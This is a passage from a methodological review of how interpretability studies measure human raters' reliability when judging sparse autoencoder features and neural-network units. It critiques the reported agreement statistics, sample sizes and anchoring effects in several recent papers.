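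Kissane and colleagues write that their two raters "collectively inspected" the features. The raters may have divided the features between them or discussed each one together. Either way, each feature received only one verdict, so agreement can't be calculated.

Bricken and colleagues' rater formed one interpretation of each feature or neuron and then scored different slices of its activation range against it, about 2.5 slices on average. Multiple scores for the same feature were therefore not repeated judgments, and if the interpretation was wrong, all of them could be wrong in the same direction. The rater had also helped write the rubric, so the study can't show whether someone who had only read the instructions would apply them the same way.

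### Comparing types of features

One rating per feature works well for comparing averages. Raters who don't know which SAE a feature came from cannot favour the new SAE, and random order prevents them from judging most features of one type when they are tired.

In the Gated study, Rajamanoharan and colleagues also removed the effect of strict and lenient raters by pairing the ratings. Each pair consisted of a Gated feature and a basic feature that the same rater had judged, from the same layer and site. In terms of the parts of a rating from the previous section, the difference within a pair is:

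difference = (T_Gated − T_basic) + (F₁ − F₂) + (E₁ − E₂)

T is the effect of the type of SAE, F is the feature effect, and E is the remainder. The rater's general strictness affects both ratings in a pair, so it cancels out. The F and E terms tend to average out over many pairs. With No, Maybe and Yes scored as 0, 1 and 2, Gated features were rated 0.13 points higher on average, with a 90% confidence interval from 0 to 0.26 (p = 0.06). Rajamanoharan and colleagues concluded that Gated features were at least comparable to basic ones, but not definitively better.

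Rating each feature once is also the most efficient way to estimate the average score. If raters have time for N ratings, the variance of the average score is (V_F + V_E)/N if they rate N features once and (2V_F + V_E)/N if they rate N/2 features twice. When V_F and V_E are equal, the variance is 50% larger under the second plan.

Single ratings give only the sum of V_F and V_E. When a rater's scores vary from one feature to the next, the features may differ in clarity, or the rater may be inconsistent. The intraclass correlation for consistency could therefore be anything from 0 to 1. Because each rater in the Gated and JumpReLU studies judged a sample from the same SAEs, comparing the raters' averages could show that one rater was stricter than the others, but not whether they would have accepted the same features or whether all of them were too lenient.

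Unreliable ratings can also hide real differences. Suppose a share q of features are clear, in the sense that a careful panel would call them interpretable. If raters accept clear features with probability s and unclear ones with probability u, the share they accept is:

a = s·q + u·(1 − q)

The gap between two SAEs then becomes a₁ − a₂ = (s − u)(q₁ − q₂). With s = 0.8 and u = 0.2, a true gap of 20 percentage points would appear as 12. If a study finds two types of SAE "similarly interpretable" but doesn't report how reliable the ratings were, the features may be equally clear, or the raters may have been too inconsistent to notice the difference.

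This matters for the JumpReLU study, which had 135 ratings for each type of SAE and found similar results for all three. Rajamanoharan and colleagues also ran an automated test on 1,000 features per SAE, in which a language model predicted activations from an explanation, and found a small improvement from Gated to JumpReLU SAEs. The two results don't contradict each other, because the automated test and the human ratings measure different things, but the human study may have been too small and noisy to detect a difference of that size.

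Bricken and colleagues' comparison is much less vulnerable to this problem, because random errors tend to shrink a gap and theirs was still 12 points on a 14-point scale. Features also did better than neurons in an automated test. A language model that had read an explanation could tell promoted words from random ones 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, where guessing would give 50%. However, the blinding may not have worked fully. The rater knew that neurons often respond to several unrelated things, and could have guessed that a jumbled set of texts came from a neuron. A second rater with the same background could have made the same guess, so good agreement would not have ruled this out.

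### The meaning of "80% interpretable"

Blinding and pairing don't correct for lenient or strict raters when a study estimates how many features are interpretable. Kissane and colleagues give an average of 80% across the 12 layers of the language model GPT-2 Small. By the formula above, raters who accept every clear feature and half of the unclear ones would reach 80% if only 60% of features were clear. Raters who accept no unclear features and miss one clear feature in five would also reach 80% if all features were clear. We can't tell these cases apart from a single set of verdicts. For an individual feature, a "Yes" may mean that the feature is clear or that the rater is lenient.

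Kissane and colleagues acknowledge that their method relies heavily on subjective judgment. They expect some false positives, where raters were overconfident about a feature with several meanings, and some false negatives, where raters missed an abstract pattern.

Their confidence intervals don't account for either kind of error. For layer 8, where 60% of the 30 features were interpretable, the 95% interval runs from 41% to 77%. For layer 4, with 97%, it runs from 83% to almost 100%. These intervals come from the Clopper-Pearson method, which treats the number of interpretable features as a binomial count. They show how much the percentage might change with another 30 features and the same raters, but not how much it might change with different raters. Judging 3,000 features per layer would narrow the interval for layer 8 to about two points on either side, but wouldn't reduce the effect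 of the raters' leniency.

The drop between layers 4 and 8 is more informative than either percentage because the same two people judged both layers. If their standards stayed the same, general leniency or strictness would not explain the drop. But the features also become more complex and abstract between these layers, and the raters expected to miss abstract features. Some of the drop may therefore reflect the raters' limits, in which case s in the formula would be lower for layer 8 than for layer 4. Blinding the raters to the layer would not fix this, because they would still miss the same patterns.

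*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) reports that the middle layers of image networks scored lower than early and late ones. Some middle-layer features represented things like vanishing points or the space between two objects, which took raters considerable effort to recognise. A rater who gives up on such a feature after one minute could easily reach a different verdict from one who looks for ten.

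### Some recent examples

A handful of papers from 2025 and 2026 illustrate how researchers now report human checks. Because this is not a survey, it can't show how common each practice is. The examples include papers from the previous sections and the study of image networks. They also include *ScopeSAE* (Zeng, Fu and colleagues, 2026), which checked a language model's ratings against human ones, and *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which used language models in place of human raters.

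| Paper | Who judged what | Raters per feature | What the paper reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* | Authors and 16 non-experts; 640 displays per layer | Not given in the main text | Average ratings by group |
| *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* | Four people and two language models; 100 features | Six | Average ratings; spread of the descriptions |
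| *C²R* | Three people; 30 features | Apparently three | 97.3% match between people and GPT-5-mini |
| *SAEExplainer* | Three people; 50 features each | One to three | Average number of correct answers |
| Zeng and colleagues | An unstated number of people; 100 features | Not stated | 91% identical scores between people and GPT-4o |
| *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* | Two language models; 25 features per SAE | Two models, three ratings each | Rank correlation of 0.74 between the models |
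| *From Input to Output* | Two researchers; 40 features | Two | κ of 0.83 between the researchers for pass or fail |

The study of image networks used blind Yes, Maybe and No ratings, much like the Gated and JumpReLU studies. It added the 16 non-experts to reduce possible bias from authors who knew the field, and both groups found features more interpretable than neurons in every layer. This is good evidence that features are more interpretable than neurons, but two groups can have similar averages without agreeing on individual features. The researchers then labelled about 6,600 features and refined the labels through "iterative cross-checking". This may well have improved the labels, but the final versions don't show how often people disagreed, unless someone also kept the originals.

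Zeng and colleagues compared human annotations with GPT-4o's, and their figures are easy to mistake for agreement between people. People and GPT-4o sorted features into four types, such as features tied to one word and features for a broader concept, and assigned similar shares to each type. For example, people assigned 42% of features to the broader-concept type and GPT-4o assigned 38%. But shares this close across all four types are compatible with agreement on anywhere from 0% to 94% of individual features. The interpretability scores are better evidence because they were compared feature by feature, and 91% were identical. However, this comparison treats the human annotators as a single rater, so it doesn't show how often two of them would have given the same score.

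*A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* measures the spread of raters' descriptions, but it gives more weight to descriptions from raters who found the images easy to interpret. If four raters see "striped fabric" and two see no pattern and write down a weak guess, the two guesses count for little, so the disagreement about whether there is a pattern at all mostly disappears from the result. The calculation also pools people with language models, so a low spread doesn't necessarily mean that the people agreed.

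*Expander Sparse Autoencoders* does report agreement between its two raters, both language models. Their rank correlation was 0.74, which doesn't reflect whether one model rated more strictly than the other. The study found that the less compressed of its two new SAEs was statistically indistinguishable from a standard one, but with only 25 features per SAE, it could have missed a real difference.

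Human studies remain small partly because they need experts. Kim and colleagues chose in-depth case studies with three experts over a controlled user study, partly because diagnosing features takes substantial knowledge of the field. Each session lasted three hours, including a 30-minute tutorial. Having a second expert repeat this work would be expensive.

In some studies, however, several people may already have judged the same features, so reporting their agreement would take little extra work. The three annotators in *SAEExplainer* chose the correct text for 43.67 of 50 features on average. If they all judged the same 50 pairs of texts, any two annotators must have agreed on at least about 75% of the pairs on average, since they can only disagree where one of them is wrong. Their agreement could also have been as high as nearly 100%. High agreement would mean that the annotators mostly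 got the same features wrong, which would suggest that the explanations were misleading. Agreement near 75% would mean that they got different features wrong, which would suggest that they were careless or that the explanations were so vague that they had to guess.

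## Studies in which several people judged the same features

Years before sparse autoencoders (SAEs) became common, three projects had more than one person judge the same parts of image networks or of BERT, an early language model. Three studies from 2026 measured agreement on SAE features and on descriptions of other network components. Their chance-corrected coefficients range from below 0.1 to 0.84.

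### Early second judgments

*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) presents a method that labels the units of an image network automatically by comparing where each unit fires with where people have already marked objects, parts, textures and colours in images. To compare these labels with human ones, the researchers took human-written labels from earlier work and had crowdworkers check them. The workers saw 15 image patches that strongly activated a unit and decided whether a label described most of them. The first workers accepted the labels of 882 out of 1,376 units. A second group judged those 882 labels and accepted between 76% and 91% of them, depending on the layer.

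These percentages cover only labels that the first group had accepted, so they don't measure overall agreement. In the last layer, the first group accepted 194 of 256 labels, and the second group confirmed about 177 of those. The paper doesn't report the second group's judgments of the other 62. κ would be 0.83 if the second group had rejected all 62 and −0.12 if it had accepted them all.

*Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), a longer version of the study, used one human description per unit. This was the most common description when raters agreed and the one with the highest confidence when they did not. The method is a sensible way to get a good label, but it removes the disagreements from the record.

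For *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022), three crowdworkers described each of about 20,000 neurons from seven networks, providing training data for the image-captioning system MILAN. They looked at the 15 images that activated the neuron most, with the active regions highlighted, and typically took about 30 seconds per description. The paper measures their agreement with BERTScore, which compares two sentences by matching words with similar embeddings and gives identical sentences a score of 1. The average score between workers was only 0.17 to 0.27, depending on the network.

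Some of this disagreement is about how far to generalise. For one neuron, the three descriptions were "chains, poles and animals", "long, thin objects" and "brown snakes". All three could accurately describe the same images, but they lead to different predictions about what else would activate the neuron.

MILAN's descriptions scored 0.31 to 0.38 against the human ones on networks it had not learned from, so they seemed to agree with people better than people agreed with each other. The two sets of figures may not be strictly comparable, because MILAN's score would have been higher if it used whichever of the three human descriptions was closest. Vague descriptions may also have an advantage. *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* (2024) found that labelling every neuron "depictions" scored better than three real labelling methods, because such a general word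 is fairly close to everything people wrote. The paper calls the human descriptions very noisy and advises against using them for evaluation. Although it also presents a competing method, the "depictions" result is a serious problem for any similarity score used this way.

Yes-or-no questions avoid this problem. *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT* (2022) examined 279 clusters of words that BERT represents in similar ways. Annotators judged whether each cluster was meaningful and whether it formed a meaningful group with its neighbouring clusters. Fleiss' κ was 0.61 for the first question and 0.64 for the second. In the final data, 87% of clusters counted as meaningful. If individual annotators said yes about that often, chance agreement was 78%, and a κ of 0.61 corresponds to raw agreement of about 91%. This is fairly good evidence that people can tell meaningful clusters from meaningless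 ones. The annotators also gave the clusters 174 different labels, but these κ values don't measure how often two people would have chosen the same label.

### Three experts and five categories

The experts in Kim and colleagues' study sorted SAE features from the language model Gemma-2-9B into the five categories described earlier: Well-Explained, Missed Syntax, Missed Context, Incoherent Splitting and Noisy Activation. Each expert had one to three years of experience in interpretability research, worked alone for about two hours and spent roughly a minute on each judgment. They gave final categories to 88, 85 and 106 features by hand. Classifiers trained on each expert's hand labels then sorted most of the rest of the 16,384 features.

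Cohen's κ between pairs of experts ranged from 0.481 to 0.663, but of the 233 features that at least one expert labelled by hand, 200 had only one label, 20 had two and 13 had three. The overlap between each pair can be calculated from the paper's count of the different features they labelled between them. The first two experts labelled 88 and 85 features, and 157 different features between them, so they had 88 + 85 − 157 = 16 in common. The other two pairs had 25 and 18 in common.

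If the κ values come from these shared features, as the context suggests, their 95% confidence intervals would be about ±0.3. The experts' true agreement could then be anywhere from fair to excellent, and the difference between the best and worst pair could easily be due to chance.

The shared features are also not a random sample. Kim and colleagues' software first recommends typical features, then those its classifier labels with the least confidence, and finally those that several classifiers label differently. Many of the features the experts saw were therefore harder to judge than average, which would lower agreement. But experts could mark a feature "Unsure" and leave it out, which would raise agreement. We don't know which effect was larger.

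Kim and colleagues report that the experts differed mainly in how strictly they separated Well-Explained from Noisy Activation. This resembles the earlier disagreement over whether a label has to cover the slow oven. Such differences should be easier to reduce than careless mistakes. For example, the experts could agree in advance how many of the 20 texts have to fit the explanation.

Across all 16,384 features, the experts' totals look much more similar than expected from their κ values. They classed 45% to 51% of features as Well-Explained and 43% to 46% as Noisy Activation, and all three found noise to be the most common failure. Some of this similarity may come from the software, which by default marks features with low automatic scores as needing revision. Kim and colleagues chose the cut-off to divide the features roughly evenly. The totals for Missed Syntax are much further apart,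 at 70, 1,187 and 820. They were based on only three, six and four hand labels, so one unusual judgment could have affected hundreds of features.

### Comparing the experts with a reference set

Kim and colleagues also compared the experts' labels with reference labels for the 233 features. They used macro-F1, which first calculates an F1 score for each category:

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

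For each category, precision is the share of an expert's labels that match the reference, and recall is the share of the reference's features that the expert found. Macro-F1 averages the five categories' F1 scores equally, so Missed Syntax and Missed Context carry two-fifths of the weight even though they contain only 27 of the 233 features.

| Source of the labels | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Automatic scores only | 0.36 |
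| One expert, hand labels and classifier labels | 0.37 to 0.41 |
| One expert, classifier labels only | 0.23 to 0.29 |
| One expert, hand labels only | 0.60 to 0.65 |
| Two experts combined | 0.50 to 0.54 |
| Three experts combined | 0.62 |

Most of the rise from about 0.40 for one expert to 0.62 for three came from replacing classifier labels with hand labels, rather than from pooling opinions. The reference set contains only features that at least one expert labelled by hand, so the group has a hand label for every feature. A single expert has hand labels for fewer than half of them and relies on the classifier for the rest. Replacing classifier labels with another expert's hand labels produced a net gain of 158 correct labels, summed over the three experts' sessions. Majority voting on the 33 features with several hand labels produced a net gain of nine.

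The group's score of 0.62 is also about the same as each expert's score on the features they had labelled by hand. The comparison therefore shows that careful human labels were much better than the classifier's guesses. It provides little evidence about whether three experts are better than one, because so few features had labels from more than one of them.

Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the reference labels reflect one author's interpretation of the categories and are not independent ground truth. Claude Opus 4.8, a language model, labelled each feature and gave reasons. The author also judged each feature and consulted the model's reasons before choosing a final label. The author couldn't see the experts' labels and took about eight hours, or two minutes per feature. An expert who scored 0.40 may have made many mistakes or may have interpreted the categories differently from the author.

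### Reading the machine's explanation first

One of the three experts read the machine-written explanations before looking at the activating texts. For one feature, the explanations included the word "missing". The expert searched the texts for this idea, found few matches and decided that the explanations needed revision. In the next stage, the expert noticed phrases such as "citation omitted", which express the same idea in other words, and changed the label to Well-Explained. The same expert reversed two other labels in a similar way.

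The other two experts formed their own interpretation first and didn't show this pattern. Kim and colleagues therefore attribute the reversals to anchoring, the tendency to rely too heavily on the first suggestion one sees. This is plausible but rests on three labels from one person. The last stage also marks recurring patterns in the texts, so the expert might have changed the labels because the evidence was easier to read. The word "missing" seems to have narrowed the expert's search, leading the expert to initially reject explanations that turned out to fit. This would be an unusual effect of anchoring, since we might expect a person who reads a machine's explanation first to accept it too easily.

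Anchoring could also make raters seem more reliable than they are. Suppose two raters who judge features independently both accept 45% of labels, both reject 25% and split on the remaining 30%. Their agreement is 70% and κ is 0.38. If, for a random third of the features, both raters instead accept the label without checking the texts because the explanation is fluent, agreement rises to 80% and κ to 0.49, even though they have checked the texts for fewer features.

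Such shared influence could have occurred at several points in Kim and colleagues' study. In the first stage, where experts look for features that arbitrarily split a concept, the software shows every expert the best-scoring explanation above the texts. The author who prepared the reference set also read a language model's reasons. Kim and colleagues recommend that future tools require users to examine the evidence before seeing any explanations. Researchers could test for this influence directly by randomly assigning raters to see the explanation first or last, then comparing their agreement and their accuracy at predicting activations.

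### Two researchers and 40 features

*From Input to Output* presents a system that describes which texts activate a feature, which output words the feature promotes, and how the two are connected. For instance, a feature might respond to words about cats and promote words such as "cute". Two researchers with experience of SAEs rated 40 of the system's descriptions without seeing each other's ratings or the system's own scores. The sample covered different layers of the model and deliberately included features with low, middle and high scores.

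| Judgment | Raw agreement | Chance-corrected agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Plausibility of the connection, 1 to 5 | 92.5% within one point | κ of 0.841 with quadratic weights |
| Pass or fail (4 or more passes) | 92.5% | κ of 0.826 |
| Type of connection, three categories | 70.0% | κ of 0.576 |

The researchers also rated the system's descriptions of the input and output ends separately, but the paper's agreement table doesn't include these ratings.

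The pass-or-fail result is strong partly because the sample was well balanced. The published figures fit only one set of counts, in which the researchers gave the same verdict on 37 features (26 of one kind and 11 of the other) and disagreed on three. At least 80% of the 250 features in the main experiment passed the system's own test of the connection, so a random sample would probably have contained fewer failures, which would have lowered κ because of the prevalence problem.

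Raters had more trouble classifying the type of connection. "Equivalent" means that a feature's input and output express the same core concept, "Shift" that they express different concepts with a clear link, and "Break" that the evidence doesn't establish a link. In the paper's examples, a feature that responds to construction materials and promotes "mortar", "limestone" and "blocks" counts as Equivalent, while one that responds to legal citations and promotes "Code", "enacted" and "statutes" counts as a Shift. A careful rater could easily put both in the same category.

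The published figures also reveal something about the 12 disagreements. Rearranging the formula for κ gives the agreement expected by chance:

pₑ = (pₐ − κ) / (1 − κ) = (0.70 − 0.576) / (1 − 0.576) = 0.29

If two raters use three categories in the same proportions, chance agreement is at least one-third. It can be lower only if they favour different categories. With 12 disagreements among 40 features, chance agreement can be 0.29 only if at least 11 of the disagreements involved the same two labels, with each researcher choosing the same one every time.

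The two researchers therefore seem to have consistently disagreed about where one category ends and another begins. One of them used one label for 12 more features than the other did, a difference of 30 percentage points. The figures don't show which label. Defining that boundary more clearly might have removed almost all of the disagreement.

This affects one of the paper's main findings. Of the 215 features with good descriptions of both ends, the paper classifies 63.7% as Shifts and 70.7% as not Equivalent. A language model helped with this classification, and the authors reviewed it. If the researchers in the human study disagreed about the boundary between Equivalent and Shift, both percentages could change greatly depending on who reviewed the features. If they disagreed about the boundary between Shift and Break, the 70.7% would be less affected, because it combines those two categories.

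### Nine evaluators and answers about components

Chouman, Sasaki and colleagues (2026), in *Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability*, built a system that answers questions about the parts of a network, such as "What does dimension 63 encode?" A language model writes each answer from stored statistics about that part. People rated the answers, rather than the parts themselves, for two networks, one that compresses and redraws pictures of faces and one that classifies small images. They scored each answer from 1 to 5 on comprehensibility, faithfulness, correctness, usefulness, specificity, trustworthiness and coherence.

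The main text reports 15 raters and the appendix reports nine for each network. These counts would agree if three people rated both networks. There were 315 evaluations for the face network and 297 for the classifier. The reliability figures are consistent with all nine raters for each network judging the same answers, 35 for the face network and 33 for the classifier. In the table below, the last five rows are averages over the seven qualities, and the chance figures are derived from Fleiss' κ.

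| | Face network | Classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Average score from beginners | 4.17 | 4.40 |
| Average score from intermediates | 4.11 | 4.00 |
| Average score from experts | 3.76 | 3.75 |
| ICC for one rater | 0.066 | 0.060 |
| Fleiss' κ | −0.022 | −0.009 |
| Exact agreement | 32.1% | 32.1% |
| Exact agreement expected by chance | 33.6% | 32.7% |
| Agreement within one point | 78.4% | 75.9% |

Chouman and colleagues argue that the coefficients are low because experts apply stricter standards than beginners, not because raters disagree at random. They say this expertise gap, which they call "a feature, not a bug", reduces the ICC even if everyone ranks the answers similarly. They regard the agreement within one point as strong practical consistency.

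Experts gave lower scores, but the gap is too small to explain the low ICC. For the face network, two evaluators gave the same score 32.1% of the time, differed by one point 46.3% of the time and differed by two or more points 21.6% of the time. The average squared difference is therefore at least 0.463 × 1 + 0.216 × 4 = 1.33. Half of this difference is the variance of a single rating that comes from raters and error (V_R + V_E in the earlier notation), which is therefore at least 0.66. If the three groups were the same size, the differences between their averages account for about 0.04 of this variance. Removing that part would raise the ICC from 0.066 to 0.070. The same calculation for the classifier raises it from 0.060 to 0.067.

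Evaluators may also differ in strictness within each group, which the group averages can't rule out. But to raise the ICC for the face network to 0.5, the nine evaluators' personal averages would need a standard deviation of about 0.8 points, twice the 0.4-point gap between the averages of beginners and experts. Expertise would not explain that much variation within groups.

The high agreement within one point is better explained by the scores being bunched near the top of the scale. If evaluators had ignored the answers and given a score of 5 with probability 33%, 4 with 45%, 3 with 14%, 2 with 6% and 1 with 2%, their average score would have been 4.01, the same as the real average for the face network. They would have given the same score 33.5% of the time and scores within one point of each other 78% of the time, and the real evaluators agreed no more often than that. Other distributions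 with a similar average would give slightly different figures, but agreement within one point is not evidence of consistency here.

Exact agreement was also slightly below chance for both networks, so the evaluators agreed on individual answers about as often as we would expect if their scores were unrelated.

Evaluators agreed slightly on usefulness, which had the highest ICC of the seven qualities for both networks (0.108 for the face network and 0.094 for the classifier). Averaging ratings improved reliability somewhat, and the mean of nine evaluators had an ICC of 0.377 for the face network. By the Spearman-Brown formula, reaching 0.80 would take about 57 evaluators.

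Chouman and colleagues also argue that evaluators agreed on which of the seven qualities were strongest, citing Kendall's W, which measures how similarly several people rank the same things on a scale from 0 to 1. W was 0.260 for the face network and 0.083 for the classifier. If W compares the nine evaluators' rankings, the average rank correlation between two evaluators was 0.17 for the face network and −0.03 for the classifier. Random rankings by nine people would produce a W of about 0.11, so the classifier result is no better than chance.

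The overall averages may still be meaningful, but they can't show whether the evaluators would have noticed a bad answer. *CLIP-Dissect* (2022) tested this by including random labels among those that crowdworkers rated for image neurons on a five-point scale. Real labels averaged 3.57 and random ones 2.61. The workers could tell the difference, although they rated the random labels higher than they should have.

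### Why the three results differ

The three recent studies differ in so many ways that no single factor can explain the gap between them.

| | Kim and colleagues | *From Input to Output* | Chouman and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgment | One of five categories | Plausibility from 1 to 5; one of three relations | Seven qualities from 1 to 5 |
| Items | Features, many of them ambiguous | 40 features with a wide range of scores | Answers from one system |
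| Raters | Three interpretability researchers | Two researchers who knew SAEs | Nine people per network, from beginners to experts |
| Ratings per item | One for most features | Two | Nine |
| Corrected agreement | κ of 0.48 to 0.66 | Weighted κ of 0.84; κ of 0.58 for relations | ICC of 0.07 and 0.06 |

The range of items is probably the main reason for the gap between 0.84 and 0.07. The two coefficients are roughly comparable, because quadratically weighted κ is nearly the same as an ICC for absolute agreement. *From Input to Output* deliberately included good and bad descriptions. Chouman and colleagues' evaluators saw answers that one system had written in much the same way. The variance estimates above imply that the underlying quality of these answers had a standard deviation of only about 0.2 points. If that standard deviation had been one point, with the same evaluators and the same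 amount of error, the ICC would have been 1 / (1 + 0.66) = 0.60.

The two researchers in *From Input to Output* must also have judged more consistently than Chouman and colleagues' evaluators, because range alone can't explain how close their scores were. They were within one point of each other on 92.5% of features, compared with 78.4% and 75.9% for the evaluators, and a wider range of quality makes such close scores less likely by chance.

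One reason may be that raters can check whether a feature's input and output are plausibly connected by comparing the words at each end. Judging whether an answer is useful or trustworthy depends more on what the reader wants from it, and a beginner may have no way to check whether the answer is faithful to the network.

*From Input to Output* provides the clearest evidence about how the task affects agreement. The same two people judged the same 40 features in both tasks, so neither the people nor the features can explain why κ was 0.83 for whether a description passed but 0.58 for the type of connection. The second task has an extra category, but the pattern of disagreements suggests that the main problem was one unclear boundary between categories. Kim and colleagues' experts also had trouble distinguishing well-explained features from noisy ones.

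The effect of shared training is harder to assess. Kim and colleagues' experts had the same tutorial, with examples of each category, yet their agreement was only moderate to substantial. The researchers in *From Input to Output* had relevant experience and agreed closely on plausibility, but not on the type of connection. Chouman and colleagues could test the effect of a shared background with their existing data by calculating the ICC separately for beginners, intermediates and experts. If experts are stricter but consistent, as the paper argues, their ICC should be much higher than 0.07.

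Finally, the best result comes from a single pair of researchers, and we can't tell whether they were typical. Another pair with the same experience might have agreed less about plausibility, or might have agreed on how to distinguish the types of connection. By contrast, Chouman and colleagues' nine evaluators form 36 pairs for each network, so one unusual pair would have little effect on the average.

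## Tasks that check raters against the network's activations

When two experts disagree about whether a feature is well explained, researchers usually can't tell which expert is right. Some tasks avoid this problem by having raters judge something that researchers can check against the network's activations, such as which of two images activates a neuron more strongly. Researchers can then count each rater's mistakes as well as the disagreements between raters.

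Raters who must pick one of two images also can't be strict or lenient, because they have no standard to set. The number of options fixes the chance level, so it doesn't have to be estimated from the answers, as it does for κ and AC1.

### From word lists to pairs of images

Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, trace the approach to the word intrusion task that Chang and colleagues introduced in 2009 in research on topic models. These models sort the vocabulary of a large text collection into topics. In the task, participants try to find the one word that doesn't belong among several words from the same topic. Among "referee", "penalty", "butter", "stadium" and "goalkeeper", nearly everyone would pick "butter". If a topic's words have nothing in common, participants can only guess.

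For image networks, Borowski and colleagues used a forced choice between two images in 2020. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) extended this test to 767 units from nine networks. Crowdworkers saw nine images that strongly activated a unit and nine that activated it very little. They chose which of two new images activated the unit more and rated their confidence on a three-point scale. Thirty people judged each unit. In the easiest version, the two new images came from the extremes of the unit's activation range.

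With natural photographs as examples, participants chose correctly about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Larger networks and larger training sets did not make units easier to interpret, and none of the newer networks did better than GoogLeNet, which was almost a decade old. Participants did worse when the examples were synthetic images generated to activate the unit. Their accuracy also fell sharply when the two new images were less extreme.

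As with the annotators in *SAEExplainer*, average accuracy doesn't measure how often participants agreed. At 80% accuracy, two people would give the same answer 68% of the time if their mistakes were independent, and 100% if they made the same mistakes. Zimmermann and colleagues released more than 130,000 responses, so other researchers could look for shared mistakes wherever several participants answered the same question.

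The study also removed much of the disagreement that comes from carelessness. Participants had to pass practice questions, received feedback after every answer, and were excluded if they failed obvious check questions or answered too fast. So their results probably overstate how well casual visitors to a dashboard would do.

### Intruder detection

Paulo and Belrose adapted word intrusion to SAE features, using whole passages of text instead of single words. They consider a feature interpretable if people can tell the texts that activate it from those that don't, even if nobody can put the difference into words. The task has four steps:

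1. The researchers choose a feature and one of ten bands of activation strength, from the weakest tenth of its activations to the strongest.
2. They draw four texts from that band, each 32 tokens long, and highlight the tokens that activate the feature.
3. They add an intruder, a text that activates other features but not this one. They highlight random tokens in it, about as many as in the other texts.
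4. The rater sees the five texts and picks the intruder. Guessing would be right 20% of the time.

A feature's score is the rater's accuracy averaged over the bands. For the invented "postponement" feature, the strongest band might contain four texts about delayed matches and hearings, so an intruder about painting a fence would be easy to spot. The weakest band might contain the texts about the slow oven, the cancelled tour and the sign asking people to wait, which would make the same intruder much harder to spot.

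The paper's authors did the task themselves on 105 features from four layers of SmolLM2, a small language model. They found the intruder 64% of the time on average, and 78% in the strongest bands. An earlier version of the paper, Paulo and Belrose (2025), reported 65% over 56 features. About a third of features scored above 80%, and one in seven scored below 30%.

The 64% score in intruder detection is better than it looks next to the 80% in the image task, because random guessing succeeds 20% of the time with five options and 50% with two. If people either know the answer or guess at random, they knew it (0.64 − 0.20) / 0.80 = 55% of the time in intruder detection and (0.80 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 60% of the time in the image task.

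Paulo and Belrose also used the design to test whether a feature's strong and weak activations look alike. In this variant, all five texts activated the feature, but one came from a different band of activation strength. When four texts came from the strongest band and one from the weakest, the language model Llama 3.1 70B picked the odd one out 51% of the time. Strong and weak activations therefore often look different, which is another reason not to judge a feature by its top examples.

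The random highlighting in this task could give the intruder away. If four texts have highlights on verbs and the fifth on "of" and "the", a rater could pick the fifth without knowing what the feature represents. The authors knew how they had placed the highlights, so they may have noticed this more easily than other people would.

### How closely the two labellers agreed

To measure agreement, two human labellers did the task on 40 features, with three to five sets of texts for each. Their scores correlated at 0.87. Scores from Claude Sonnet 3.5, a language model, correlated at 0.86 with one labeller's and 0.69 with the other's. Paulo and Belrose call this agreement promising.

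However, scores based on so few questions are very noisy. With four questions, a feature's score can only be 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%. If a labeller's true accuracy on a feature is 64%, the standard error of the score is 24 percentage points.

This noise makes 0.87 surprisingly high. Suppose the features' true accuracies have a standard deviation of 25 points around an average of 64%, and the two labellers are equally good but see four different sets of texts per feature. The expected correlation between their scores is then:

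variance of true accuracy / (variance of true accuracy + variance from luck) = 0.0625 / (0.0625 + 0.0420) = 0.60

A value of 0.87 would require the true accuracies to have a standard deviation of about 38 points, which would mean raters solved most features either almost always or almost never. But in the larger sample, more than half of the features had scores between 30% and 80%.

A more likely explanation is that both labellers saw the same sets of texts. Some sets are easier than others, whichever feature they come from, so two people who answer the same questions will tend to get the same ones right. In that case, the 0.87 reflects the labellers finding the same questions hard, and new questions about the same features could produce a different ranking.

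The correlation also doesn't show how often the labellers picked the same text. If one is right on only the first two of four questions about a feature and the other on only the last two, both score 50%, but they never give the same answer. Researchers could easily report exact agreement for this task, as well as how often both labellers made the same mistake. Two people who guess and are both wrong will choose the same text only a quarter of the time. If labellers who were both wrong chose the same text much more often than that, the supposed intruder probably matched the apparent pattern better than one of the activating texts did.

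The difference between 0.86 and 0.69 is harder to explain as chance. Both correlations use the same 40 features and the same model scores, and a standard test for comparing such overlapping correlations (Williams' t) gives p < 0.001. Claude's results therefore seem to have resembled one author's more than the other's, so a study with only one human labeller could have reported either figure as the agreement between people and the model.

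The comparison on 105 features has a firmer basis, because a person answered 10 to 20 questions about each feature and Claude answered 50. The rank correlation between their scores was 0.83. Other strong models had correlations of 0.76 to 0.80 with the human scores. The much smaller Llama 3.1 8B had a correlation of 0.52 and found the intruder 27% of the time.

The strong models mostly agreed more closely with one another, at 0.85 to 0.90. This may be because they answered 100 questions per feature, which made their scores less noisy, rather than because they approach the task differently from people. Under the same assumptions as above, a human score from 15 questions has a reliability of about 0.85. Correcting for this would raise a human–model correlation of 0.83 to about 0.9.

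### Crowdworkers and rare concepts

In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) ask crowdworkers to select which of 15 images contain a concept, such as "lizard", without judging the neuron itself. The researchers then calculate the correlation between the workers' answers and the neuron's activations across the images. A good explanation names a concept that is present when the neuron is strongly active and absent when it isn't.

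In earlier crowdsourced studies, raters usually judged whether an explanation matched the images that activated a neuron most. Oikarinen and colleagues point out that this method ignores weaker activations and doesn't show whether other images of the same concept leave the neuron inactive. For example, the label "animals" would pass this test for a neuron that responds only to lizards.

Covering the whole activation range by having three workers check all 50,000 images would cost about $600 per explanation. The researchers therefore showed workers a small sample that included many of the images most informative about the correlation, then reweighted the results to correct for this selection. They used SigLIP, an image-and-text model, to estimate in advance which images contained the concept.

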